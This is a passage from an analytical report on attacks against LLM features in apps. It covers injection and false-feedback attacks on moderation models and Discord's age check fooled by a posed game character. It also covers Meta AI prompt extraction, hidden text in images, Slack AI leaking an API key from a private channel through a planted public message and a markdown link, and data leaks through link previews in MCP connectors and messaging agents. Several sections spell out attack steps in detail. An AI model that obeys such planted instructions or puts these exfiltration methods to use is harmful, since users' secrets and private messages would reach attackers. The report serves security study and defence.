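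OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which may be too slow and expensive to check everything on a platform. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for subtle subjects, for risks with few training examples, and for cases where quality and an explanation matter more than speed. For its own moderation, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content a similar internal model should examine. This is sensible, but a post that fools the smaller classifiers may never reach the internal model.

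OpenAI developed the models with ROOST, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox set up to build shared safety tools, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. Discord and Roblox's role in ROOST shows that social platforms are interested in this kind of tool, but it doesn't show that either company moderates posts with these models.

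In one test of resistance to prompt injection, each model did worse than the general model it came from. The system prompt told the model not to say "access granted" unless the user met a secret condition, and the user tried to get the phrase anyway. The larger model scored 0.728 out of 1 and the smaller one 0.512. OpenAI considers this less important because it doesn't recommend the models as chatbots. But a moderation model still reads text from strangers, some of whom want their posts approved. The test took place in a chat, however, so the scores don't show how often a post could change a moderation decision.

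*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 LLMs as moderators and ran a small injection test on one of them, DeepSeek-v3.1. When the model had to find every violation in a text, simple injected instructions had little effect, but instructions that gave it a role to play reduced its F1 score from 0.57 to 0.42. In a second task, which required applying a particular community's rules, a different injection lowered its score only from 0.60 to 0.58. Dong and colleagues concluded that the models' difficulty with changing rules came mainly from poor reasoning, not injection. That is plausible for the second task, but a test of one model with one kind of injection is weak support for a general claim.

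Dong and colleagues also found that about 72% of the violations GPT-4.1 reported under the rules for shopping reviews were real (a precision of 0.72). Under the rules for a live esports chat, which allowed most insults, its precision fell to 0.51. They suspect that the model reacted to offensive-sounding words even when the rules permitted them, much as the older Perspective had reacted to swearing.

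*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026), the toughest recent test, examined five guard models, which screen text before another system acts on it. Extra training for one guard cut the success rate of attacks it had not been trained on from 75% to about 1%, but an automated search still beat that guard on 47 of 50 items. The search could try up to 300 times per item and see the guard's score each time, which an ordinary user could not do. Even without any attack, the guards missed between 11% and 72% of the harmful items in the test.

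Training on examples of attacks seems to help LLM moderators, as it helped most of the classifiers in 2018, but in both cases some attacks still got through. There is much less evidence about moderation on real platforms. Dong and Kanwat tested models without the account histories, posting limits and human reviewers that an app might also use. Their results show that the models can fail, but don't measure how often someone gets a forbidden post approved on Instagram or X by adding an instruction to it.

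### Getting someone else's post removed

A person can also attack a post by reporting it. Suppose that when five people report a post, a neighbourhood app hides it until a moderator has checked it. A café owner and four friends report a bad review as harassment, and the app hides it. If the app also counts hidden posts against their author, the reviewer might lose their account after this happens a few times. The attack doesn't require tricking a classifier, because anyone who can gather five accounts can trigger the rule.

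An LLM that read the review could prevent this by noticing that it only complains about cold soup. But an LLM can also give too much weight to what someone tells it about a post. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* with posts from two hate-speech datasets. They asked a model whether a post was hateful or normal. They then gave it a false comment that appeared to come from a human reviewer and argued for the wrong answer, and asked it to judge the post again.

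Some of the comments only disagreed with the model. Others proposed a different standard for hate speech, gave a misleading explanation of the post, or did both. The table shows results for comments that did both, on a collection of posts in which much of the hatred is indirect.

| Model | Hateful posts judged correctly, before and after | Harmless posts judged correctly, before and after |
|---|---|---|
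| GPT-5.1 | 76% → 61% | 77% → 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 86% → 61% | 67% → 24% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94% → 57% | 36% → 2% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 73% → 70% | 71% → 15% |

All four models lost a larger share of their starting accuracy on harmless posts than on hateful ones, so a false accusation generally worked better than a false excuse. Qwen3-8B's result on harmless posts is less significant than it looks because the model had already labeled most of them hateful. Llama 3.1 8B, which Lu and colleagues tested separately, was instead easier to mislead into labeling a hateful post harmless. A platform would therefore need to test its own model against both false accusations and false excuses.

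When GPT-5.1 received a neutral request to reconsider the post after the false comment, its accuracy fell by a further 9% to 14%. Prompts that asked for explicit reasoning or warned the models about misleading feedback helped but did not solve the problem.

The experiment gave the attacker a reviewer's role, which is realistic for a dishonest moderator or someone who has stolen a moderator's account. The findings apply to ordinary user reports only if an app passes the reporter's explanation to the model and the model treats it like a reviewer's opinion. The researchers tested decisions about single posts, not account bans or a live reporting system. The results are therefore good evidence of a weakness in the models, but only weakly indicate how often people lose their accounts because of false reports.

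A platform could avoid this weakness by counting reports in ordinary code and keeping the reporters' words out of the prompt. But this would also remove honest explanations that help the model, such as one pointing out that a harmless-looking phrase is a local slur. A platform could instead let the model read the explanations but require a person to approve any ban.

False feedback can also do more lasting damage if a system learns from it. Perspective's website let users say that a score was wrong, and Hosseini and colleagues warned in 2017 that attackers might use this to teach the system to give certain phrases low scores. They did not test whether this would work.

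### Facial age estimation on Discord

Facial age estimation also uses a numerical threshold. A model trained on faces of known ages estimates the user's age from the camera image, and the app compares the estimate with a limit such as 18. The model does not need to identify the person or look up their date of birth. Such systems usually add a liveness check, which tries to confirm that a live person, not a picture, is in front of the camera.

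By April 2025, Discord, a chat app popular with gamers, was testing face scans in some regions to check users' ages. *Age Verification Using Facial Scans* (Schneier, 2025) reproduces a statement in which Discord said that the scan ran on the user's device and that neither Discord nor its vendor stored the information used for the check. Schneier, a security specialist, added that he looked forward to videos of people beating the system with disguises.

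In July 2025, Discord was checking the ages of UK users who wanted to see adult content, because of the UK's Online Safety Act. Users could scan their face or an identity document through a company called k-ID. On 25 July, Dany Sterkhov posted on X that Sam Porter Bridges, the main character in the *Death Stranding* games, could pass the face scan.

According to GamesRadar+'s *UK's controversial online safety law requires Discord users to scan their face*, Discord's age check asked for a short video instead of a photograph, with instructions such as "close your mouth". That should stop someone from holding up a picture, but the game lets players pose the character and change his expression, so the face on the screen could follow the instructions. PC Gamer tried this and received Discord's confirmation that the user was an adult. A still image of a game character on a magazine cover did not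 seem to work.

The Express Tribune's *Players in UK are bypassing age verification using Death Stranding 2*, citing The Verge, reports that the character also passed Reddit's check, which was made by a different company, Persona. This suggests that the weakness was not specific to k-ID. Some other articles, including TechRadar's *Gamers are getting around Discord's new UK age verification tools*, relied on PC Gamer's report, so the number of articles is not a reliable measure of how many people had tested the method.

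This was evasion rather than prompt injection. The age estimate itself may well have been reasonable, since the character has the face of the actor Norman Reedus, who is an adult, and the model apparently classified it as an adult's. The liveness check failed because it accepted a face that could move on request without establishing that the face belonged to a person. A more accurate age model would therefore not have fixed the problem.

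Discord's privacy protections also made cheating harder to discover. GamesRadar+ quoted Discord's assurance that the video selfie "never even leaves your device". If so, neither Discord nor k-ID could review the recordings later to find those that showed a game character. PC Gamer also said the system could not go back and check whose face it had accepted. Keeping the videos would have allowed an audit, but would also have created a collection of users' faces that could be stolen.

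It is also unclear how much harm the trick did, because the published tests show that the check could fail but don't measure how many children got past it. GamesRadar+ presented the trick as a way for privacy-conscious players to avoid a face scan, and many of them may have been adults who were entitled to see the content anyway.

In February 2026 Discord announced a much larger system. From early March, all users worldwide would get teen settings by default, and adults would have to prove their age for full access, according to The CyberSec Guru's *Discord Is Testing Incode for Age Verification*. The article says thieves stole 70,000 identity documents four months before the announcement, which helps explain why many users objected.

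Most adults might not need a face scan or an identity document, however. EFF's *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026) reports that Discord planned to estimate most users' ages from their devices, their activity and how long they had held their accounts. Only people whom this "age inference" could not classify, or classified as minors, would need a scan or document to remove the restrictions, which include limits on direct messages and a ban on speaking in the large audio channels that many communities use for events.

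Posing a game character would not fool age inference, but a child using an older relative's account might be mistaken for an adult. An adult with a new account might have to scan their face because the system has too little information about them. The face scan would also still be the next step for teenagers the system had correctly identified, who have the strongest reason to try to fool the scan.

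## Meta AI in WhatsApp: extracted instructions and text hidden in images

Discord ran its face scans on the user's device so that nobody else would see the video. WhatsApp can't easily do the same with its AI features, because the LLMs behind them often need more computing power than a phone has. So the messages have to go to a server, even though WhatsApp promises that only the people in a chat can read them.

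### What Meta AI can read

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone encrypts each message and only the recipients' phones can decrypt it, so WhatsApp's servers pass it on without being able to read it. But every phone in the chat holds a readable copy, and the phone's owner can send that copy elsewhere, including to an AI feature.

Meta AI, the general assistant, has no ongoing access to people's chats. In August 2025 a viral message warned WhatsApp group administrators that AI could read their messages and extract personal information. Arutz Sheva's *ההודעה הוויראלית בווטסאפ הפחידה רבים* responded by citing Meta's help centre, which says the assistant reads only messages that mention @Meta AI or that someone chooses to share with it.

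That someone may be another member of the group. A setting called Advanced Chat Privacy stops others in a chat from using its messages for AI features, according to TechRadar's *WhatsApp says forcing blue Meta AI circle on everyone*. It also stops them from exporting the chat.

Meta can read a user's ordinary chats with Meta AI. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* reports that in May 2026 Meta added an alternative, Incognito Chat, which deletes conversations by default and runs on a system that Meta says it can't see into. WhatsApp also uses this system, Private Processing, to summarise unread messages and suggest wording. eWeek's *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* reports that Meta plans to extend it to Side Chat, which would give a user private AI help inside a conversation with other people.

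### How Private Processing works

*Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a Meta white paper last updated on 20 October 2026, explains what happens if the returning member of the tenants' association taps a button to summarise the messages she missed.

Her phone first obtains a credential proving that it runs the real WhatsApp app without identifying her. It then connects through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides her internet address from Meta. The relay leads to a trusted execution environment, a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the people running the computer can't read it.

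Before sending any messages, the phone requests an attestation, a report signed by the processor that identifies the software in the virtual machine. The phone checks the report against a log kept by another company, Cloudflare. If Meta had secretly installed different software, the check should fail. The phone then encrypts the messages with a key that only it and the virtual machine have. The LLM writes the summary, and the system keeps no copy of the messages afterwards.

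All of this protects the messages from Meta and from outsiders, but it doesn't check their content. If a stranger in the group writes an instruction to AI assistants, the phone encrypts it and sends it with the other messages, and the LLM reads it.

### Injection in Meta's threat model

Meta's engineering post *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) lists three kinds of attacker, including malicious users who target other users, and gives prompt injection as an example of an attack unique to AI. In the white paper, Meta accepts that an injection could let an attacker exfiltrate someone's messages in some uses of an LLM. Meta argues that features built on Private Processing don't share data with anyone else, so an injection couldn't send the messages anywhere.

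This kind of defence is good because it still works when the model follows the attacker's instructions. But Meta's claim is too strong for features that can search the web. To get current information, the model writes a search query based on the user's prompt and the conversation. The query leaves the protected environment in readable form and goes to Meta, which passes it to a search company.

Meta limits each web search query to 100 characters and allows up to five queries per prompt, partly to reduce the risk from prompt injection. Those 500 characters could still hold a home address or a bank account number. However, the text would go to Meta and the search company, which are unlikely to be working with the attacker, and Meta says it does not link queries to the user's identity. Users can see the exact queries and turn web search off.

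Meta also paid for an outside audit of the summary feature. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes 115 person-days of work by the security company NCC Group, mostly reading source code. The auditors considered all LLMs vulnerable to prompt injection, but concluded that here it could at worst produce an incorrect summary, because the model had no access to sensitive functions. They also expected other people in the chat to notice the attacker's message.

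An incorrect summary can still cost someone money, since it could give the member of the tenants' association the wrong bank details. She asked for the summary because she hadn't read the messages, so the stranger's note being visible would help her only if a neighbour noticed it and warned her.

In their audit, Bakos Lang and colleagues also found that someone who joins a group late might be able to obtain earlier messages. The newcomer may not receive those messages, but the other members' phones still have them. When one of those members asks for a summary, the LLM can receive the older messages together with an instruction the newcomer has sent. Elsewhere in the audit, they describe how a manipulated summary could include a link that sends conversation text to an attacker when someone clicks it. They rated the newcomer's attack low risk and recorded it as fixed.

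At the time, the phone sent only text for summarising, which on Android included picture captions. The auditors warned that if the service began to read images, an attacker outside the chat could hide instructions in a meme and wait for an unsuspecting member to share it. Meta's latest white paper includes calls and media in its definition of "messages", so such an attack may become a practical concern, although the paper does not describe summarising images.

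Another audit, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), found that someone could compromise the virtual machines by injecting environment variables, which are settings that programs read from the system. This is a conventional server attack rather than prompt injection, because it doesn't depend on an LLM following instructions.

### Getting an assistant to recite its instructions

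System prompt extraction means getting a model to output its system prompt, which is in the same context as the rest of its input. Telling the model to keep the prompt secret only adds another instruction that a user may get around.

People began manipulating chat-app assistants almost as soon as they appeared. In 2023, users got Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, to recite its instructions. The same year, a user asked Discord's chatbot, Clyde, to play a late grandmother who had worked in a napalm factory, and it explained how to make napalm. Discord shut Clyde down in December 2023. Snap kept My AI, and in January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission referred to the Justice Department a complaint about the chatbot's possible risks to young users.

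In *System prompt exfiltration of Meta AI agent in WhatsApp*, rizi85 published text obtained from Meta AI using what the post calls simple prompt injection techniques. The text gives the date as 1 December 2025, and the post appeared about a month after the test.

Most of the text concerns the assistant's personality. It tells the assistant to mirror the user's tone and grammar closely, keep answers short, avoid moralising and not use any of a list of phrases such as "it's important to". It also tells the assistant never to refuse a request, particularly a political, sexual or morally questionable one, though the model's training or a separate filter could still make it refuse. Near the end, the text names the model as Llama 4 and the user's country as Romania.

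An extracted prompt may be partly or wholly invented. When people asked Google Translate what it was, it answered that it had a job and a family, and a model asked for its instructions can make up plausible ones in the same way. One test is to ask again in new chats and from other accounts, since invented text would probably vary more than copied text. Another is to look for facts the model could not have learned in training, such as the date and the country. *WhatsApp collects more data from customer support and the official chatbot* (Duong, 2026) lists general location among the data Meta receives when people use the chatbot, so at least this part of the text probably came from Meta's software.

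The rest is less certain. rizi85 published a single version and didn't report repeating the test. Tunguz's *The Prompt as PRD* reprints text that a Reddit user obtained from Meta AI in WhatsApp, which begins quite differently from rizi85's version. Both could be real, because Meta can change its prompt or use several at once, but neither confirms the other.

Private Processing might allow a much better test of whether an extracted prompt is genuine. Meta keeps the system prompts for these features private, but their hashes, short codes calculated from a file's exact contents, are public. A researcher who extracted a prompt could calculate its hash and look for a match. A match would be close to proof, but a mismatch would mean little because one missing space changes the hash. This wouldn't have helped with the Romanian prompt, which came from an ordinary Meta AI chat.

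Meta closed the report as "informative" after about a month, without a reward. It replied that the bug bounty doesn't pay for ways to bypass a model's safeguards when generating content, and did not say whether the text was genuine. The researcher thought this showed a lack of concern for security, and compared a system prompt to an application's source code, which an attacker could study for weaknesses.

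That comparison is reasonable, but studying a program's code does not give access to its users' files. The extracted prompt was in the researcher's own conversation, and the only personal detail in it was about the researcher. Other people's chats were not in that conversation, so no wording could have made the model repeat them. To get those chats, an attacker would also need a tool that fetches other people's data without an authorisation check, or a way to put instructions into a victim's conversation. Revealing a system prompt would be more dangerous if it contained a password or described such a tool, but this one did neither.

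### The support chatbot's instructions, October 2026

WhatsApp also has a separate customer support chatbot, which began replacing the old contact form in July 2025, according to 9to5Mac's *WhatsApp streamlines in-app support process* (2025). In October 2026, some of the chatbot's instructions became public without anyone tricking it.

Dan Saltman, founder of the privacy company Redact, examined 545 WhatsApp help centre pages and found 102 blocks of instructions in the source code of about 80, according to РБК-Украина's *Скандальный слив кода*, which relays a WIRED report. Visitors could not see the blocks on the page, but anyone who opened the source code could read them.

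Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026) describes several of the extracted instructions. On the page about deleting an account, the chatbot had instructions not to recommend contacting a data protection authority or other regulator. On the page about reporting or blocking contacts, it had instructions for users who mentioned lawyers or legal action. It was to avoid quoting or interpreting WhatsApp's terms of service and privacy policy, and not to mention privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, even if the user brought them up first. Many of the other instructions were mundane directions to refer users to official support channels.

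The evidence that this text is genuine is far stronger than the evidence for the extracted Meta AI prompt. It was on WhatsApp's website, journalists found it in archived copies from 9 October, and Meta acknowledged it. WhatsApp spokesman Joshua Breckman blamed a technical error and said the text was meant for the chatbot, not for users. Meta had removed it by 18 October.

Breckman said the instructions were there because support chatbots should give advice about WhatsApp, not legal advice. This makes sense for the rule against interpreting the law, which an LLM could easily get wrong, but it is less convincing as a reason for not mentioning regulators. Telling users that they can complain to a data protection authority requires no legal interpretation, and people in the EU have that right under the GDPR. Breckman also said that WhatsApp gives users clear information about their data rights.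 The leaked text shows what Meta told the chatbot to do, but not how it answered users.

The error could also have affected other companies' AI systems. An assistant that reads web pages might have found the hidden text while helping someone delete a WhatsApp account, followed it, and left out the regulator. Infobae reports that Breckman did not say how long the instructions had been exposed or whether outside chatbots had read them.

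### Text hidden in an image

The NCC Group auditors had worried about instructions hidden in a meme. *Indirect Prompt Injection via Vision Channel* (ElVec10, 2026), a self-published report dated 24 April, describes something similar on the meta.ai website.

The attacker makes a picture of a winning raffle ticket and spreads it through social media or messaging apps. Large text tells the "winner" to upload the picture to Meta AI and type a short phrase. Below the ticket is a line so faint that most people would miss it, worded as the user's own request for help finding a raffle confirmation in their email. When the victim uploads the picture and types the phrase, Meta AI reads the faint line as part of the request, describes the prize and offers to search the victim's inbox for the confirmation. It then shows Meta's genuine dialog for connecting a Gmail or Outlook account.

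The attack continues only if the victim clicks "Connect" and grants access. The dialog uses OAuth, a standard way to give one service access to an account on another without sharing the password. The victim does consent, but in the false belief that Meta AI needs the emails to verify a prize.

Even then, the permission goes to Meta AI, acting for the victim, and the attacker has not obtained any emails. To read them, the attacker would need another injection that made the assistant send them somewhere. ElVec10 mentions this possibility but doesn't demonstrate it, so the report's severity rating of "Medium-High" seems overstated. The connection would still make a later injection more harmful, because the assistant could now read years of private emails and any login codes that arrive by email.

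ElVec10 also tried more direct wording. Two versions ordered Meta AI to show the dialog. Both succeeded, but the assistant quoted the planted text or remarked on how faint it was, which might have alerted the victim. Meta AI blocked a version that claimed to authorise the connection. Only the line phrased as a request for help produced the dialog with no warning. ElVec10 concluded that a detector Meta had introduced that month looked for commands and missed text that only expressed a need. That explanation fits the four results, but the report doesn't give the number of attempts for each version.

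The report includes no reply from Meta and doesn't show that the attack works inside WhatsApp. No independent confirmation of the attack is known. Good Morning America reported that users could not upload images to Incognito Chat when it launched the following month, so the attack would have failed there at the first step.

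## Slack AI and the leak from private channels, 2024

The raffle ticket attack could persuade someone to connect their inbox to Meta AI, but ElVec10 never showed a way to get the emails to the attacker. In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor had already shown how to get private data to an attacker in Slack, a workplace chat platform that Salesforce owns. The data was a secret from a private channel that the attacker couldn't open. This is the clearest early case of what can go wrong when an AI search feature reads public and private messages together.

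### How Slack AI finds an answer

A company that uses Slack has a workspace, which its staff divide into channels for teams, projects or topics. Only members can read a private channel, but anyone in the workspace can search and read a public one without joining it. Slack AI was an add-on that summarised long conversations and answered questions, according to an article from The Register excerpted in Slashdot's *Slack AI Can Be Tricked Into Leaking Data From Private Channels*.

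Like the assistant in the tenants' chat, Slack AI searches for related messages before the LLM answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Slack's engineers say the search uses the asker's permissions, so it retrieves only messages that person could find with the ordinary search. The model does not retain the messages after the request, and only the person who asked can see the answer.

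PromptArmor's attack did not break the permission test, which controls who can read a message but not whose messages can influence an answer. When a developer asks Slack AI a question, it can search the developer's private channels and every public channel in the workspace. A colleague who can't read the developer's private notes can still post a message in a public channel that the LLM will read alongside them.

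That colleague can't see the answer, so stealing the secret also requires a way to send it from the victim's screen to the attacker.

### The demonstration, step by step

The secret in PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* was an API key, a string of characters that lets a program use another company's service. Anyone who obtains such a key can often use the service as if they were the key's owner. A developer had saved the key in a private channel with no other members, as people do when they keep notes in Slack.

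The attacker had an ordinary account in the same workspace. They created a public channel, added nobody to it, and posted one message. The message started with the name of the service, as if it were about to give the key, which made it a good match for searches for that key. The rest told the LLM to reply with a fake error message and a link inviting the reader to log in again. The link's address contained a placeholder word that the LLM was supposed to replace with the real key. The attacker didn't know the key and never had to query Slack AI.

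Later the developer asked Slack AI for the key. The search found both the developer's private note and the attacker's public message, and the software added both to the LLM's context. The LLM then followed the instructions in the attacker's message and showed the developer an error message with a link whose address contained the key.

Web addresses often carry information in this way. For example, a weather site might use an address ending in "?city=Leeds" to choose which forecast to show. The link in Slack AI's answer was written in Markdown, a simple formatting code that can display chosen words in place of an address, so the developer would see the key only by hovering over the link. If the developer clicked, their browser would request the full address from the attacker's server. The attacker could then read the key in the server's log, regardless of what page the developer saw next.

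Slack AI's answers normally cite the messages they draw on, which should have exposed the attacker's channel. But the only citation pointed to the developer's own private note, so a suspicious developer who checked it might have felt reassured. The attacker's message also didn't appear on the first page of search results.

PromptArmor doesn't explain why the citation was missing. In its second demonstration the citation did point to the attacker's channel, so PromptArmor concluded that the citations were somewhat random. This may be because the LLM chose them as it wrote the answer, which would make them no more trustworthy than the rest of its output. Slack now says only that answers "may include" citations.

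### What the attacker needed

The attacker needed an account in the victim's workspace, so an outsider could not have carried out this version of the attack. SC Media described it as an insider attack. This is an important limit, but private channels are meant to keep information from other people in the same workspace, and a large company may have thousands of employees and contractors in one. PromptArmor pointed out that Disney, Uber, EA and Twitter had all suffered leaks through Slack before.

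The victim also had to ask a question that would retrieve the attacker's message, and then click the link. An attacker who was a colleague would often know which services the company uses and what people tend to look up, which makes the first condition easier to meet. PromptArmor noticed that the developer's question also brought up other messages about API keys, and suggested, but didn't demonstrate, that an attacker might not need to name a particular secret.

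Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, stressed that the API key was only an example. An attacker could use the same method to steal a salary figure, a diagnosis or the name of a company the employer planned to buy. The attacker could also leave several messages in public channels and wait for someone to ask about any of these subjects.

PromptArmor did not publish a success rate. It wrote that Slack AI was highly likely to follow instructions in a message, but its examples show only that the attack could work. Needing the developer to click a link would also have stopped some attempts, since an error message in place of an API key might make a developer suspicious.

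### Phishing and hidden text in files

In PromptArmor's second demonstration, which did not need a secret, the attacker again posted an instruction in a public channel with no other members. This time the instruction concerned messages from a particular person, such as the victim's manager. When the victim asked Slack AI to summarise that person's messages for the day, the answer contained a link to the attacker's site.

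This is phishing, which means tricking people into handing over passwords or other information, often through a fake login page. Victims can inspect the sender of an ordinary phishing message, but here the link came from the company's own assistant in reply to the victim's question. The attacker could name any employee in the instruction, so PromptArmor warned that attackers could use the method to target executives through the people who report to them. Slack AI cited the attacker's channel in this example, so a careful reader might have noticed the attack.

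On 14 August 2024 Slack AI began to use files as well as messages, including documents from connected services such as Google Drive. PromptArmor had finished its tests before then but expected the change to make the attack much easier. Someone outside the company could hide instructions in a PDF as white text on a white background. If an employee downloaded the PDF and uploaded it to Slack, the instructions could reach the LLM even if the attacker had no account.

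That prediction was reasonable, because the LLM would receive text from a file much as it receives text from a message, but it was unconfirmed. Salesforce did not respond when SC Media asked about it. Workspace owners and administrators could stop Slack AI from reading files, and PromptArmor advised them to do so until Slack fixed the problem.

### The disagreement with Slack

PromptArmor reported the problem to Slack on 14 August, the day Slack AI started reading files. Slack asked for more information on 15 August, and PromptArmor sent videos and screenshots and said it intended to publish. After another question and answer on 16 August, Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient. PromptArmor published its findings the next day.

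In its reply about PromptArmor's first video, Slack said that the information was in a public channel, which every member of the workspace can search without joining it, and added, "This is intended behavior." PromptArmor did not dispute this, and also called the search of public channels a desired function in its article. The two disagreed about whether the result was a security flaw.

Slack's reply dealt only with permission to read the attacker's message, and didn't address whether that message could change what Slack AI did with a secret from somewhere else. Willison thought the reply showed that Slack did not yet understand the nature or severity of the problem. Slack may have described the video accurately, since the message was in a public channel. Its engineers also had a good reason to search public channels, because employees often need answers from teams they don't belong to.

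The attack was also easy to misunderstand. Willison called it a little hard to follow, and PromptArmor later edited its article to clarify that the attacker didn't need to be in the private channel and the victim didn't need to be in the public one. PromptArmor praised Slack's security team for replying quickly and trying to understand the issue.

Six days is a short time for coordinated disclosure, in which researchers give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it. PromptArmor argued that it had to publish so that customers could turn off the risky settings, particularly after the change to files. The argument is fairly strong, because Slack had just declined to treat the reported behavior as a flaw and customers could act on the warning. PromptArmor also had a commercial interest in the publicity, because it sells a service that monitors the AI features in other companies' products.

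Slack deployed a patch on the day PromptArmor published. In a statement the following day, Slack (2024) said that "under very limited and specific circumstances" someone with an account in the same workspace could have phished other users for certain data. It said it had no evidence at that time of unauthorised access to customer data. Slack didn't name PromptArmor, but it mentioned a researcher's blog post of 20 August about Slack AI, so there is little doubt that the patch addressed PromptArmor's finding. Salesforce did not directly confirm this to SC Media.

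A spokesperson used similar language in ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages*, saying that an attacker could have tricked a user into sharing sensitive data by crafting a phishing link. The victim did have to click a deceptive link, but this description omits the more unusual part of the attack, in which Slack AI took the secret from a private channel and put it into the link. In ordinary phishing the victim types in a password, but here the victim might not have known they were sending anything.

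No real theft by this method is known. Slack's assurance is useful but limited evidence. Slack gave it one day after publication, and because the company doesn't store Slack AI's search answers, its investigators probably couldn't have checked old ones for suspicious links. They could have searched public channels for messages like PromptArmor's, unless the attacker had deleted them.

Slack did not explain in its statement what the patch changed. It now lists several protections for its AI features, including a filter on web addresses, to prevent phishing, and changes to how it assembles the context, to reduce prompt injection. Administrators can adjust or switch off a separate content filter, which by default tries to block prompt attacks, but the other protections remain in place. It is unclear from the list which of these measures, if any, Slack introduced in August 2024.

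### Link previews and leaks without a click

The developer in PromptArmor's demonstration could have avoided the theft by not clicking the link. Link previews can make the theft possible without a click, because the app automatically requests the link's address, including any secret in it.

In August 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger explained this problem in Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*. "Unfurling" is Slack's word for making link previews, which Slack does by default for links in messages from both people and Slack apps. A Slack app is an add-on that a company or outside developer can write, such as a chatbot that answers questions in a channel.

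An employee might ask one of these chatbots to summarise a web page that contains an attacker's instruction to write a link to the attacker's site, with the first message of the conversation added to the address. If the chatbot follows the instruction and posts the link, Slack's servers fetch the address and deliver the message to the attacker. Rehberger posted a link to his own site through a Slack app, and his server's log recorded a visit from Slack's link-expanding bot. These requests come from Slack's servers, so a firewall on the company's own network might not detect them.

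A user might notice that a link's address contains part of a conversation. Rehberger suggested that an attacker could hide the text with "ASCII smuggling", which writes it in special characters that screens usually don't display. But the preview would already have sent the data by the time anyone inspected the link.

A developer can turn the previews off by setting `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to false in each message the app posts. This is easy and reliable because Slack's ordinary software enforces the settings, whatever the LLM writes. It only prevents the automatic request, so a person who clicks the link can still leak the data. Because the settings are in the chatbot's code, its users depend on the developer to add them.

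In *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, a short note on Rehberger's article, Willison (2024) wrote that he had not thought of this route before and that Discord handles links in a similar way. Rehberger's article was about chatbots that developers add to Slack, not the built-in Slack AI. PromptArmor's attack on Slack AI still needed a click, and the company did not report that Slack fetched the link in the answer automatically.

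### Anthropic's Slack connector, 2025

The following year Rehberger found the same flaw in a widely used Slack connector from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The connector let an AI agent read and post Slack messages, but it did not turn previews off. Anthropic had published it as an example for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard it had introduced for connecting AI agents to other programs.

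In Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory*, Rehberger demonstrated the attack with Anthropic's Claude Desktop app. A user asked Claude to analyse a document and post a summary for colleagues in a private Slack channel. The document contained a hidden instruction to read the latest message in another channel and include it in a link. Claude posted the link, Slack fetched it to make the preview, and Rehberger's server received the message.

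In a second demonstration, a file of program code contained an instruction in invisible characters. A developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to analyse the file. The agent then read another file, which held passwords and keys, and posted a link that included that file's contents. When the link was an image link, three different Slack programs requested the address, so the attacker received the data more than once.

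These demonstrations show that allowing a connector to post in only one private channel does not keep data inside the company, because the preview request goes to an outside server. A company that overlooks this might expect a manipulated agent to do nothing worse than show a strange message to the channel's members, and might therefore let the agent post without asking for approval.

Rehberger said that most AI systems asked users to approve such actions by default, but he thought that many people switched this off over time. An approval request would help only if the user read the full message and recognised what was in the link.

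Rehberger reported the flaw to Anthropic on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the connector two days later, but Rehberger could not tell whether his report was the reason. Anthropic had stopped maintaining the software and did not plan to fix it, but agreed that he could publish. At the time, the connector still had more than 14,000 downloads a week. Rehberger inferred there might be tens of thousands of vulnerable installations. However, automated systems often download the same software repeatedly, so the number of companies at risk could have been much smaller.

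The flaw now has an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, NIST's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail*. Companies that still use the connector can fix their own copies with the two settings Rehberger recommended in 2024. He also suggested an option to allow previews only for approved sites, so that they would still work for, say, a company's own documents.

### Which combinations leaked in 2026

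By early 2026 many people were talking to AI agents through messaging apps. PromptArmor returned to the subject of data leaks in *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, with a public test page. Users could have their agent write a link to the page, which recorded whether the app requested a preview and what data the address contained. They could also report which agent they had tested, including agents that had not triggered a preview.

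PromptArmor named Telegram with OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can message through chat apps, as exposed by default. In *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews*, Apostol reported that the tests also found leaks from Microsoft Teams with agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and from Slack with certain bots. Apostol also lists Discord as affected but doesn't say which agent leaked there.

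These results are useful as a list of combinations to check. They don't show how common the problem is, because the people who visited the page chose what to test, and PromptArmor relied on them to identify their agents. Preview settings might also differ between two companies that use the same agent in the same app. A positive result shows that the app would deliver data if an agent wrote it into a link, but not how easily an attacker could make the agent do so.

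The remedy is again a setting, since OpenClaw users can turn off Telegram previews with one line in a configuration file. PromptArmor says that data then stops reaching its test page. OpenAI has built a safeguard against its agents leaking data through the addresses they fetch themselves, but the messaging app makes the request for a preview, and the agent's developer may not control that app. PromptArmor therefore wants messaging apps to let people turn off previews for a single chat or channel. A team could then keep previews in normal conversations and disable them wherever an AI agent posts.

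## Grok as a public reply assistant on X

The Slack attacks were meant to read private text, but people who manipulate Grok on X usually want it to publish something for others to read. Users of X, then called Twitter, had already done this to another bot in September 2022, when they took over the replies of remoteli.io, a recruitment startup's GPT-3 bot.

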